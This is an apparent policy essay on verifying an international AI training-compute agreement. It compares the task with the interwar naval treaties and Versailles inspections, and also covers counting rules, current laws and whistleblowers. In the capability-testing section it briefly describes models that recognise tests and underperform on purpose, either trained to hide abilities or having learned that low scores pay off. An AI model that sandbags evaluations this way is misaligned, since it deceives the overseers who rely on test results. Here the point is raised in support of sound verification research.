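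Developers could also train models to refuse work that violates an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would also work only if developers could not remove the refusals by retraining, which takes far less computation than training a new model.

### Slow conversion and visible conversion

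Design rules make conversion slow, while monitoring makes it visible. Other governments have time to react equal to

W = C + R − D

where C is the time that conversion takes, R is the time the forbidden run then takes, and D is the delay before anyone notices. For an ordinary site with 10,000 H100s and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, C is a few hours and R is about three days. Even if the power sensors raise the alarm in seconds, governments have only about three days to act. An audit of the records at the end of the month would come after the model was finished.

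One rule in the naval treaties did increase C. The 1930 treaty let Japan keep the battleship *Hiei* as a training ship if it removed guns, armour and some of the boilers. Japan rearmed the ship after leaving the treaties, and the work took about three years, ending in January 1940. It included a general modernisation, so the comparison with the one year the tenders took is rough. But a shipyard had to put back what Japan had removed under the treaty, whereas the tenders had been designed for easy conversion.

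For a data centre, the nearest equivalent is to remove the fast links between pods. To train across the whole site, an operator would then have to buy and install new networking equipment. This would probably take weeks at a large site, and cameras could show the technicians at work. Replacing chips that could run models but were very inefficient at training them would take longer. Scher and Thiergart say some of today's specialised inference chips are not limited enough for this.

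Design rules also keep working after a party expels the inspectors, because the slow cables stay in place until somebody replaces them. This matters because Japan converted its ships after it had left the treaties, when inspectors would have had no right to be there. Its rivals knew from December 1934 that it was leaving, but they lacked a reliable count of the ships it could convert and a reliable estimate of how long each would take. Inspections during the treaty years could have given them both.

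Design rules burden honest users. Slow links would make some permitted services impossible, and the limits would need revision as training methods changed, just as the aircraft limits of 1922 needed revision. Monitoring doesn't restrict the hardware's design, but it reveals more about how the owner uses it. An agreement could let operators choose between the two. A site that only served text could accept slow links and fairly light inspection, while one that needed fast links for video or scientific work would have to accept sensors, re-runs and inspectors who could cut the power.

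## Warships heavier than their declared tonnage

Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers broke the naval treaties even before Japan changed their guns, because they weighed much more than declared. Italy and Germany also built ships heavier than their official tonnage. This kind of cheating needed no hidden factory, foreign base or front company, because anyone could see the ship in harbour and only its declared tonnage was false. An AI limit based on training compute would also depend on a number that outsiders can't easily check.

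### What a ton meant

A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so naval architects can work out its weight from the part of the hull below the waterline:

W = L × B × T × k / 35

W is the weight in tons of 2,240 pounds. L, B and T are the length, beam and draught (the depth of the hull under water) in feet. k, the block coefficient, is the share of a box of those dimensions that the hull fills. Thirty-five cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton.

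A ship floats deeper with full tanks, so the negotiators at Washington had to agree on how it should be loaded when its tonnage was measured. One option was to include a fixed share of its fuel. The Americans objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. According to Naval Gazing, the compromise was standard displacement. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States defines it as the displacement of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with its ammunition and stores but no fuel or reserve boiler water.

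Declared tonnage excluded fuel and reserve boiler water, which every ship carried at sea. To check a declaration, an outsider had to read the ship's draught, calculate its total weight and subtract whatever was in those tanks. That required the exact shape of the hull and the fuel records, and the owner held both. The treaty also let navies keep their own tonnage figures for ships already in service, so the totals agreed in 1922 mixed several national methods of measurement.

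The German battleship *Bismarck* shows how little of the excess was visible. Germany declared a standard displacement of 35,000 tons, but the real figure was nearly 41,700. The ship was almost 814 feet long and 118 feet wide. At full load it weighed 50,900 tons and drew a little over 34 feet, so k, the fraction of a box of that length, width and draught filled by the underwater hull, was about 0.55. For a ship of that shape, the undeclared weight added roughly four feet of draught. An attaché could estimate the length and width from a photograph, but not how deep the ship would float with empty tanks.

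Naval Gazing guesses that a navy could hide an excess of about 30 per cent by reporting a false draught, and that a larger excess would look increasingly suspicious.

### How heavy the ships were

Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation* (1982) reports the excess for Japan's *Nachi* and *Atago* classes. The *Bismarck* figure comes from kriegsmarinemsw (2015), a blog on German warships. The other weights are the usual ones in naval reference works, which differ by a few hundred tons.

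| Ship or class | Declared tons | Actual standard displacement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nachi* and *Atago* classes (Japan) | 10,000 | About 13,000 | 30% |
| *Mogami* class (Japan) | 8,500 | About 11,200 | 32% |
| *Zara* class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13–17% |
| *Littorio* class (Italy) | 35,000 | About 40,700 | 16% |
| *Deutschland* (Germany) | 10,000 | About 10,600 | 6% |
| *Admiral Graf Spee* (Germany) | 10,000 | About 12,100 | 21% |
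| *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* (Germany) | 26,000 | About 32,000 | 23% |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

Hall says only that each cruiser in the *Nachi* and *Atago* classes "reportedly" displaced 3,000 tons more than declared, and refits in the 1930s may account for part of that. If the figure is right, the excess across the eight ships totaled 24,000 tons, enough for two more heavy cruisers.

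Japan set the tonnage of the *Mogami* class before it had a design. According to Navypedia, the naval staff calculated that it could lawfully build 50,955 tons of cruisers by the end of 1936. It planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, which used all but 55 tons of that allowance. It then asked for fifteen guns and twelve torpedo tubes on each 8,500-ton ship, and the designers started from plans for a heavy cruiser.

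Germany's large ships came under a separate agreement with Britain. In June 1935 Hitler's delegates offered to limit the German navy to 35 per cent of the British one, and refused to discuss anything else until Britain accepted. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, the British Admiralty wanted the deal because it would bring reliable information about German shipbuilding. Germany also accepted the Washington and London limits on individual ships.

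The false weights also affected the 35 per cent limit. Britain's Washington allowance for capital ships was 525,000 tons, so Germany's share was 183,750 tons, enough for five ships of 35,000 tons. Five ships as heavy as *Bismarck* would have totalled almost 40 per cent of Britain's allowance.

### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

In August 1936 aviation fuel exploded aboard the *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia*, one of the overweight ships, and damaged its bow. The ship went into a British dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs. Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog, says it had been on station off Spain. Another account says it left Tangier on its way home from a visit to Germany, reached Gibraltar on 25 August and stayed about two weeks. Both accounts say the British examined the cruiser and concluded that it was over 10,000 tons.

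The blog's claim that they could tell this easily is probably an exaggeration. They could measure the hull in a dry dock, and could have read the draught before the ship went in. But *Gorizia* carried about 2,600 tons of fuel and water when full, and its excess was only about 1,700 tons. Unless they knew what was in the tanks, they could have mistaken an overweight cruiser for a lawful one with more fuel on board. The armour was better evidence, because a belt 150 millimetres thick was hard to reconcile with eight 8-inch guns, a speed of 32 knots and a weight of 10,000 tons.

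The dockyard reported its findings to London. Britain made no formal complaint, and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised the matter with Rome. He may have thought it was a bad time to do so, since Britain was trying to limit Italy's role in the Spanish Civil War and wanted Italy to join the new London Treaty.

Italy joined the treaty in December 1938. Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938) reports that Britain then told the Italian ambassador it did not intend to build beyond 40,000 tons unless another European country did. Italy's *Littorio*, launched the year before, was designed to weigh more than that.

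### How rival navies judged the figures

With no inspectors, the powers apparently meant to rely on naval attachés, officers posted to their embassies. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found that attachés rarely complained about too little information, except on Japan's Pacific islands. That is weak evidence that they had enough, since an attaché who believed a false figure had no reason to complain.

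Naval experts compared a foreign ship's guns, armour and speed with what their own country's designers could fit into the same tonnage. When a Japanese cruiser seemed too powerful for its declared tonnage, either Japan had lied about the weight or the ship was fragile. According to one story, the British navy's chief designer said the Japanese must be either building their ships out of cardboard or lying.

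Many experts preferred the first explanation. A September 1938 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, quotes the New York Times as saying that many British and American experts had believed for years that Japan was over-arming its ships. It also mentions reports that the 8,500-ton cruisers were unseaworthy. The false tonnage was easier to believe because the ships did have some real faults: welds on the first *Mogami*s had failed during trials, and a typhoon damaged two of them in 1935.

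The Admiralty also had a reason to want *Bismarck*'s declared tonnage to be right. It had supported the 1935 agreement as a source of information, which false figures would have made worthless. According to kriegsmarinemsw, the British did not learn the ship's full-load weight until after the war.

### Lies, mistakes and loopholes

Some of the excess was not deliberate. Designers had to predict the weight of thousands of parts years before a yard assembled them, and errors of a few per cent were normal. But unintentional errors should make some ships too light and others too heavy. The American cruiser *Pensacola* was about 900 tons under the 10,000-ton limit, and the British battleship *Nelson* was more than 1,000 tons under 35,000. All the ships in the table were too heavy, most by more than a tenth, and errors alone are unlikely to explain that.

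Japan lied about the tonnage of the *Mogami* class, declaring 8,500 tons while the designers seem to have been working to about 9,500. Most of the remaining excess weight came from miscalculation and from the steel the navy added after the welds failed.

Germany's designers also knew that *Bismarck* was too heavy. According to NavWeaps' *The Ship*, the designer Heinrich Schlüter wanted to change the side armour but could not, because the design was already 7,600 tons over the limit and others were proposing ways to lighten it. The excess may have begun as a technical problem, but Germany kept declaring 35,000 tons after its designers knew the figure was too low.

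The clearest account of a deliberate decision comes from Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, who testified at the Nuremberg trials about an earlier design for two battleships. According to his testimony, reproduced on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Hitler at first approved only 18,000 to 19,000 tons because he did not want to endanger the talks with Britain. Raeder admitted that the navy already expected the ships to reach 25,000 to 26,000 tons once it added a third gun turret. He also said navies customarily announced new designs as late as possible, but he was on trial and had every reason to make the decision sound routine.

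Other navies found ways to add weight without lying. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into aircraft carriers, which the treaty limited to 33,000 tons each, but it could not build workable carriers at that weight. Another clause let navies add 3,000 tons to existing capital ships for protection against air and submarine attack, and the United States decided that this covered the carriers. For most of their careers it listed them at 33,000 tons with a note, although they weighed 36,000.

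In the comments below Naval Gazing's article on the Washington Treaty, a reader writes that the United States reclassified half the ammunition space in one class of cruisers as an emergency reserve, so the shells stored there did not count toward the ships' tonnage. The article's author adds that a navy could keep a ship's liquid-filled torpedo protection dry most of the time and leave the liquid out of its declared tonnage. Neither gives a source, but both examples fit a definition of tonnage that counted what a ship was "intended" to carry in war and let its owner say what that was.

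False figures did more damage to the treaties than loopholes like the *Lexington* clause, because the other powers could read the clause and object to it but could not object to a declared draught they did not know was false.

### Did the powers keep the naval treaties?

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study concluded in 1968 that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, including the Anglo-German agreement. It says the evidence did not support the charge at Nuremberg that Germany had built capital ships above the agreed displacement. Half a century later, Naval Gazing described "extensive cheating by the Japanese, Italians and Germans". Hall also writes of Japanese deception.

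The later writers are right about the weights. The 1968 study's discussion of compliance covers the German ships, Japan's island bases and the Turkish Straits, but not the weight of Japanese and Italian cruisers, which accounted for much of the cheating. Its assessment of *Bismarck* is easier to defend on narrow legal grounds. The powers raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, and Hitler renounced the agreement with Britain in April 1939, more than a year before the navy commissioned the ship. The finished ship may therefore not have broken any limit still in force, although Germany had declared a false weight for it.

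The study is more convincing if honouring a treaty means keeping to its main terms. While the treaties applied, no party secretly built an extra battleship, and their cruisers carried guns of the permitted size. Naval Gazing argues that even the cheating was limited, and that rivals were better off facing a "10,000-ton" cruiser of 12,000 tons than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns.

Hall thinks the treaties hardly limited Japan's strength after the first cuts to its battleships. Japan built up to its allowances while Britain and the United States stayed below theirs, and it timed many ships for completion in 1937, just after the limits ended. These legal steps changed the balance of power more than the hidden tonnage did.

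Hall also writes that a ship "could be easily measured", which made navies simpler to limit than armies. A navy could easily measure a ship if it had the ship in its own dock and access to the tanks, but the treaties gave nobody the right to examine another country's ships this way.

### Estimating training compute

Developers usually estimate the computation used to train a language model with a formula that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised in 2020:

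C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

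The formula works well for ordinary training. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, close to the company's own figure.

As with displacement, the parties would have to define how to count training operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if only the parameters in use are counted and 6 × 10^25 if all are. The smaller figure is correct, because the computer skips the other parameters for each token. But an inspector who had only the model file and a vague rule could be wrong by a factor of 18.

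Honest developers can also disagree about how to count training operations. To save memory, many discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about 8ND operations instead of 6ND, a third more. A treaty would have to specify whether the repeated operations count.

Inspectors could instead estimate the total computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. They could count the chips and log the days, much as attachés could estimate a ship's length and beam. The share of top speed is harder to observe, as a ship's draught was. Suppose a developer trains the model in the worked example at 40 per cent of top speed but reports 33 per cent. Its declared total falls from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25, just below a limit of 10^26.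 Inspectors would need workload verification to catch this.

A false declaration of that size would matter less for AI than it did for warships. The extra 17 per cent of tonnage helped *Gorizia* carry thick armour, but 30 per cent more training compute makes a model only slightly better. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, developers would get the same benefit from about six weeks of ordinary progress. An agreement could allow a margin of that size and concentrate on finding much larger amounts of undeclared compute.

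### What the count can leave out

The formula was designed for pre-training, but a growing share of the computation comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Writing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token. Suppose the model in the worked example writes 10^13 tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Writing the attempts takes 2 × 10^25 operations and training on them takes 6 × 10^24, so counting only the tokens used in training would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

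Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can hide far more. Suppose the same large model acts as a teacher and writes 2 × 10^12 tokens, and a developer uses them to train a student with 10 billion parameters. The student's total depends on what the rule includes:

| What the rule counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Also the teacher's work in writing the data | 4.1 × 10^24 |
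| Also the teacher's own training | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The first and last totals differ by a factor of about 1,000, and only the first falls within the 10^24 ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The last total probably overstates what the student gained, because a small model can acquire only part of its teacher's capability. It would also count the teacher's full compute again for every student trained from it. But the first total counts nothing for the teacher's contribution.

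Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. A company can train a finished model a little more and sell the result, and another company can do the same with that version, so the total amount of training keeps growing even if each addition is small.

Physics limited how much weight a navy could hide, because a ship with twice its declared tonnage would have floated far too low. No such limit applies to how much compute badly chosen counting rules could miss. Those rules would also influence how developers work. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* that limits on battleships pushed competition into cruisers, which Japan built as substitutes. Similarly, if a rule counted only pre-training, developers would have a strong reason to move work into reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

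### How current rules count

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, such as publishing safety plans or reporting incidents. None of the laws discussed below bans training above its threshold.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | Computing power used in training, with no detailed method |
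| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Work meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | The original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |

The American order left the definition about as open as the Treaty of Versailles did when it limited German ships to 10,000 tons without saying how heavily loaded a ship should be when measured. The later laws are more careful. California counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot escape the law by switching number formats. The EU law refers only to floating-point operations, but it expressly includes the generation of synthetic data. Its list of examples does not mention training the model that generates the data.

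In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on estimating training compute. Developers may use the 6ND formula or work from their hardware, and the Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Three companies that each added 30 per cent of the original compute in turn could nearly double the total without any of them exceeding that threshold.

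The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Training the student in the table takes only about 80,000 H100-hours, which would cost far less than that.

All these rules rely mainly on the developer's own estimate, as the naval treaties relied on declared tonnage. This may be enough for a disclosure law, because a company gains little by lying and its employees can report it. A government that wanted to break an international limit would gain much more by lying.

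### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could avoid much of the counting by testing whether the model itself can, for example, break into a protected computer network or complete a research project unaided. A good test would give the same result whether the ability came from a large training run, a better method or learning from a larger model. The naval equivalent would have been to ignore tonnage and limit a ship's speed, armour and firepower, the things an enemy had to worry about.

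Regulators can only test a model that exists, so a test at the end of training comes too late to stop a dangerous model from being built. Testing at intervals during training would help, though a dangerous ability might still appear between tests.

Results also depend on the testers, because a model may fail a task with a simple prompt and succeed with better instructions, more time or the right software. Testers who see a model succeed know that it has the ability, but if it fails, they may simply not have found a way to bring the ability out.

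Models can also sometimes recognise a test from its artificial setting, and may then act more cautiously than in real use. They may underperform, either because a developer has trained them to hide an ability or because they have learned that a low score leads to a better outcome. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, examine the model's internal workings, or train it briefly on the task to see whether its score jumps. These methods make an ability harder to hide, but none can yet prove that the model lacks it. They also work best with full access to the model, which a cheating government would try to refuse.

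It therefore makes sense to use both compute thresholds and capability tests. Inspectors can use a threshold to decide, before training begins, which runs to examine, and tests to catch models that turn out more capable than their compute suggested. Under the EU law, the Commission can already place a model below 10^25 in the stricter category because of its abilities or its reach. With both measures in use, a party that trained a student model with a declared total of 1.2 × 10^23 would still have to explain why the model performed like a much larger one.

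## Leaks, paid informers and the Allied response

Tests and measurements can show that a declaration looks wrong, but they rarely show who falsified it or why. To learn that, the Allies often depended on people who knew and chose to tell: paid informers, an aircraft maker who had lost a fortune, opposition politicians and journalists. By the end of 1926 the Allied governments had a fair picture of what Germany was doing, but they still withdrew their inspectors.

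### Rewards for informers

After German officials obstructed its early visits, the Control Commission began paying for tips. The secret rules, which Tanner quotes, allowed an informer up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever the inspectors found, to a maximum of 10,000 marks. The money came from funds that the German government had advanced for the inspectors' allowances.

The reward was small for the risk. It reached its maximum of 10,000 marks for a find worth 400,000. If the rules meant ordinary paper marks, that maximum was worth roughly $100 to $250 in 1920, and inflation had cut it to less than $2 by the end of 1922. German courts sentenced pacifists who revealed illegal arms dumps to between 10 and 15 years in prison for treason, and members of secret paramilitary groups murdered people they considered traitors.

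According to Tanner, the commission claimed that 20 million denunciations had given it nearly perfect information. That number is hard to believe, because it would mean about one tip for every three people in Germany and 600 for every inspection the commission made. Either the figure is a misprint for a much smaller one or the commission was boasting. Inspectors also spent time on some worthless tips, including a rumour that a factory was making baby carriages that could turn into machine guns. Paying only for actual finds gave informers a reason to be accurate, but it did not stop people from passing on gossip without pay.

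### The Junkers leak

The Allies paid nothing for the most damaging disclosure. Hugo Junkers had lost heavily on his aircraft works outside Moscow and gave members of the German parliament details of the German programme in Russia. Tanner writes that Social Democrats then passed the story to the *Manchester Guardian*. The paper's Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, published it on 3 December 1926 under the headline "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany". Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), which reproduces a passage from Frank McDonough's history of the Weimar Republic, says the article described an agreement between Junkers and the Soviet government to build military aircraft factories.

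Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, took the matter to parliament on 16 December. He said the army had become a state within a state and that officers had travelled to Russia on false passports. He also named four ships that had brought shells from Leningrad to Stettin that September and October. *Crisis in Reichstag*, a press report of the debate, describes members shouting "knave" and "traitor" at him before the Nationalists walked out together. The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, declined to respond to the details because they concerned past events. His government lost a vote of no confidence the next day.

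The army had also shipped its Fokker fighters to Russia from Stettin in 1925. Allied inspectors were still in Germany when Scheidemann spoke. With four ships' names and two months to search, they could have compared his account with the port's records in a few days. Tanner writes that the Allies took no action, even after the Soviet side confirmed the story.

About two years later another Social Democrat published letters to Junkers and the code that went with them. In the code, Junkers was "the firm N.N.", the Defence Ministry was "the special group", and aeroplanes were "cases". The inspectors had lacked this kind of documentary proof, but they had left by the time it was published.

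Junkers talked because he had lost money, and the people who exposed Captain Lohmann's secret naval fund the following summer did so for the same reason. None of the best-known leaks came from the Germans at the Lipetsk flying school. Soldiers and engineers who believed in the work, and whose careers depended on it, had little reason to talk, while investors and political opponents had more.

### Ossietzky and Kreiser

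Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer, wrote about aviation for *Die Weltbühne*, a left-wing weekly edited by the pacifist Carl von Ossietzky. On 12 March 1929 the magazine published an article by Kreiser under a false name. Most of its five and a half pages covered German aviation in general, but the last page and a half described the army's secret work with Lufthansa at a station on the coast and a hidden military department at an airfield near Berlin.

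The government could not decide how to respond, because more details might come out if it ignored the article, and prosecuting would mean admitting that the article was true. The Foreign Ministry, which was preparing for an international disarmament conference, resisted a trial for more than two years.

The court heard the case in secret in November 1931. Two government witnesses testified that Kreiser's information was correct and should have stayed secret. The defence wanted to prove that foreign governments already knew it, but the judges refused to hear any of its 19 witnesses. They ruled that a citizen owed loyalty to his country and could not denounce its treaty violations on his own initiative. Kreiser and Ossietzky each received 18 months in prison.

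Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before an amnesty freed him at Christmas 1932, but the Nazis arrested him two months later. He won the 1935 Nobel Peace Prize for his work against German rearmament and died in 1938 without regaining his freedom.

The *New York Evening Post* noted at the time that critics of Germany would cite the court rather than the article. Foreign governments had less reason to doubt two German officials who had confirmed the story under oath than the anonymous journalist who wrote it. The verdict was close to a confession, but no Allied government used it to demand an investigation.

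### Why knowledge changed so little

Britain and France disagreed from the start about what a German violation meant. When Allied leaders met at San Remo in April 1920, the Italian prime minister, Francesco Nitti, said that Germany was either acting in bad faith or facing real difficulties. He and Lloyd George, the British prime minister, thought the German government was mostly sincere. The French prime minister, Alexandre Millerand, replied that the Germans "had constantly told lies and cheated and haggled", according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study. The British therefore saw each new report of missing weapons as a reason to be patient, while the French saw it as a reason to punish Germany.

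Pressure worked when the Allies agreed. On 5 May 1921 they jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted their demands on disarmament and reparations. Germany gave in, and by the autumn it had carried out most of the military terms. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr without Britain in 1923, inspections almost stopped.

The Allies tried a milder penalty in 1925. Their troops were due to leave the area around Cologne that January, but the Allies kept them there because the general inspection had found continuing violations. Germany suspected that France was using disarmament as an excuse to hold on to the territory.

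The Locarno treaties ended this dispute. In 1925 Germany, France and Belgium promised to respect their common borders, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. The Allies left Cologne, and Germany joined the League of Nations in September 1926. General Morgan, the British inspector, believed that the Allies had agreed to withdraw the Control Commission in exchange for Germany's signature at Locarno. Officially there was no such bargain, and in February 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the inspectors would leave once Germany had met its obligations (Hansard, 1926).

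Hansard records Chamberlain saying on 24 November that "a certain number of points" were still outstanding. The *Guardian* published its story nine days later. On 12 December the Allies agreed with Germany to withdraw the commission, and the last inspectors left at the end of January 1927, about eight weeks after the story appeared.

The news from Russia may have made the Allies more reluctant to punish Germany. Tanner argues that they had come to see a German-Soviet alliance as a greater danger than German treaty violations. A public quarrel over Lipetsk might have pushed Germany closer to Moscow. War on the Rocks adds that American policymakers were indifferent, that British and American companies wanted business in both countries, and that France could not act alone.

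Marshal Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. TIME's *Momentous Transition*, a report from the week of the handover, commented that Foch "of all men best knows it is not true". It still defended the decision, arguing that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe and that the Allies could not hold a great republic to the letter of the treaty forever.

The commission's final report was much harsher, concluding that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming", as quoted in War on the Rocks. Germany had destroyed a great many weapons under Allied supervision, so "never disarmed" is an exaggeration, but the claim about its intentions is closer to the evidence.

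Few people could read the report. The Allies sent it to the League in July 1927, and the League kept it in its archives. In November 1933, more than nine months after Hitler became chancellor, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would publish it. Anthony Eden, a Foreign Office minister, replied that this was a matter for the League (Hansard, 1933). That same week, a Belgian senator had extracts published in the press. According to *Germany’s Obligations*, a New Zealand newspaper article, they described hidden arms, new fortifications, a militarised police force and military training for young people.

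The League still had the power to investigate but never used it. During the peace negotiations France had wanted to oblige the League's Council to investigate any German violation, but President Wilson objected, and the final text left the decision to the Council. In practice a member state first had to complain, and after September 1926 it would have had to do so with Germany sitting on the Council. The League's military experts had no right to inspect, and they left in 1930. That June the Allies gave up their most direct means of pressure when they withdrew their last troops from the Rhineland, more than four years before the treaty required.

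A rough calculation shows why better intelligence alone would not have changed much. A government that is considering a violation faces an expected cost of

E = d × a × L

where d is the chance that others detect it, a is the chance that they act once they know, and L is the loss if they do. Suppose d is 80 per cent and a is 5 per cent. The expected cost is then 4 per cent of L. Perfect detection would raise it only to 5 per cent, while an even chance of a response would raise it to 40 per cent. In Germany after Locarno, a was close to zero.

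### From too low to too high

The Allies learned from leaks that Germany was building an air force, but they learned little about its size. After the inspectors left, the Allies relied mainly on attachés. The Germans watched and guided the attachés' travels, and the attachés seldom saw the new airfields in remote areas.

Where evidence was lacking, each government relied on what it already believed. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found that French intelligence consistently overestimated German violations until 1935, which made France less willing to discuss revising the treaty. In the same years, British estimates of German air power were too low. Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister in June 1935, had assured the public that Britain was well ahead in the air.

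Germany encouraged the low estimates while it was weak. In 1933 it announced that foreign bombers had dropped leaflets over Berlin, and hinted that the bombers were Soviet. No such flight had taken place, but the story supported Hitler's claim that Germany was defenceless.

In March 1935 Germany unveiled the Luftwaffe and said it was already stronger than the Royal Air Force. To make the claim believable, Germany sent a hand-built Dornier 17 bomber to air shows, where it outran several foreign fighters. No factory could have produced that model in quantity, and the production version had smaller engines and was considerably slower. German officials also gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh a tour of their factories and let him fly their aircraft. He told Allied officials that Germany was too strong to attack. Neville Chamberlain, by then the British prime minister, took that assessment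 with him to Munich in 1938, where Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia.

The first error made Britain slow to rearm, and the second made it reluctant to resist. Inspectors could have corrected both by counting combat-ready aircraft. Governments judging a rival's AI from leaks and public demonstrations could make the same errors, because a developer can hide a strong model or show only the best of a hundred attempts by a weak one.

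### Imposed and negotiated treaties

The 1968 study attributes good compliance to negotiated terms rather than to inspection. It found no violations of the treaties that demilitarised Spitsbergen, the Åland Islands and parts of the Finnish-Soviet border, or of the naval agreements that Turkey made with Greece and the Soviet Union. The parties had negotiated all of these agreements, none of which had inspectors with powers close to those of the Control Commission.

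The finding is somewhat persuasive, because a country that helped to write the terms is more likely to think they serve its interests. Turkey disliked the rules that demilitarised the Straits, but it kept to them and persuaded the other powers to change them at a conference in 1936. Germany asked for revisions for years and got almost none.

The comparison is weak evidence against inspection, though, because the study counted only detected violations. Allied officers were searching Germany for violations, while nobody had the right to weigh the overweight cruisers that the study missed. Inspectors on board would have detected more violations of the naval treaties, though countries would probably have committed fewer.

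The drafters also made inspection strongest where they expected refusal. France demanded it in Germany because it was sure that Germany would cheat, while nobody demanded it on Spitsbergen. Violations were therefore more likely in the inspected places to begin with, so their number is a poor measure of how well inspection worked.

Germany's own record is a better test, because the terms were imposed throughout, yet compliance rose and fell. It improved after the joint Allied ultimatum of 1921 and collapsed during the Ruhr occupation, so Allied unity evidently mattered as well as German resentment. Consent did not guarantee compliance either, since Germany and the United States both accepted the 1936 rules restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships and both abandoned them in the Second World War, the United States on its first day in the war.

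The lack of inspectors could also harm a party that was complying. In the 1920s and 1930s American officials came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, despite its promise not to. Japanese records did not support this, according to the study. Only a visit could have settled the question, and without one the suspicion helped convince Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty.

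Two later treaties separate the effects of consent and inspection more clearly. The Soviet Union freely joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles combined consent with inspection. For thirteen years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched the traffic leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The United States did not accuse Russia of testing a banned missile until 2014, long after the inspections had ended. Relations had also worsened by then, so the earlier apparent compliance cannot be attributed to inspection alone. Still, these cases suggest that consent reduces the wish to cheat and inspection reduces the opportunity.

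### Who would report a forbidden training run

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks at companies that train the largest AI models. A company may not punish them for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. The EU's whistleblower directive, which extends to contractors and former staff, was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 proposed similar protection across the United States.

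Such rules address a problem that has occurred at OpenAI, which until May 2024 had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

But the laws protect people who report a company to a government. If the government itself ordered the forbidden training run, it would probably classify the project, and telling foreign inspectors about it could be a crime. Ossietzky lived in a democracy with a lively press, yet its judges put loyalty to the state above a treaty the state had signed. Each party to an AI agreement would therefore need to let its citizens report directly to the inspectorate and exempt those reports from its secrecy laws.

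The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 200 people has a one per cent chance of leaking in a year, P, the chance of at least one leak, is 87 per cent. With ten people it falls to about 10 per cent, so a small team running a few hidden clusters would be much safer from leaks than a national project. Fear matters just as much as team size, because it lowers p, the chance that any one person leaks. If p falls to 0.1 per cent, a 200-person project has only an 18 per cent chance of a leak each year. The formula also overstates the risk of a leak, because a secret project selects people for loyalty.

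In a closed state, the chance that any one worker reports a secret programme in a given year (p) can be very low. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but the West got its first detailed account from inside only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. At a similar rate, the chance that someone would report a secret AI project with 200 staff would be well below one per cent a year. Whistleblowing would therefore expose cheating in the United States far more often than in China, and American negotiators would have reason to object to an agreement that relied on it.

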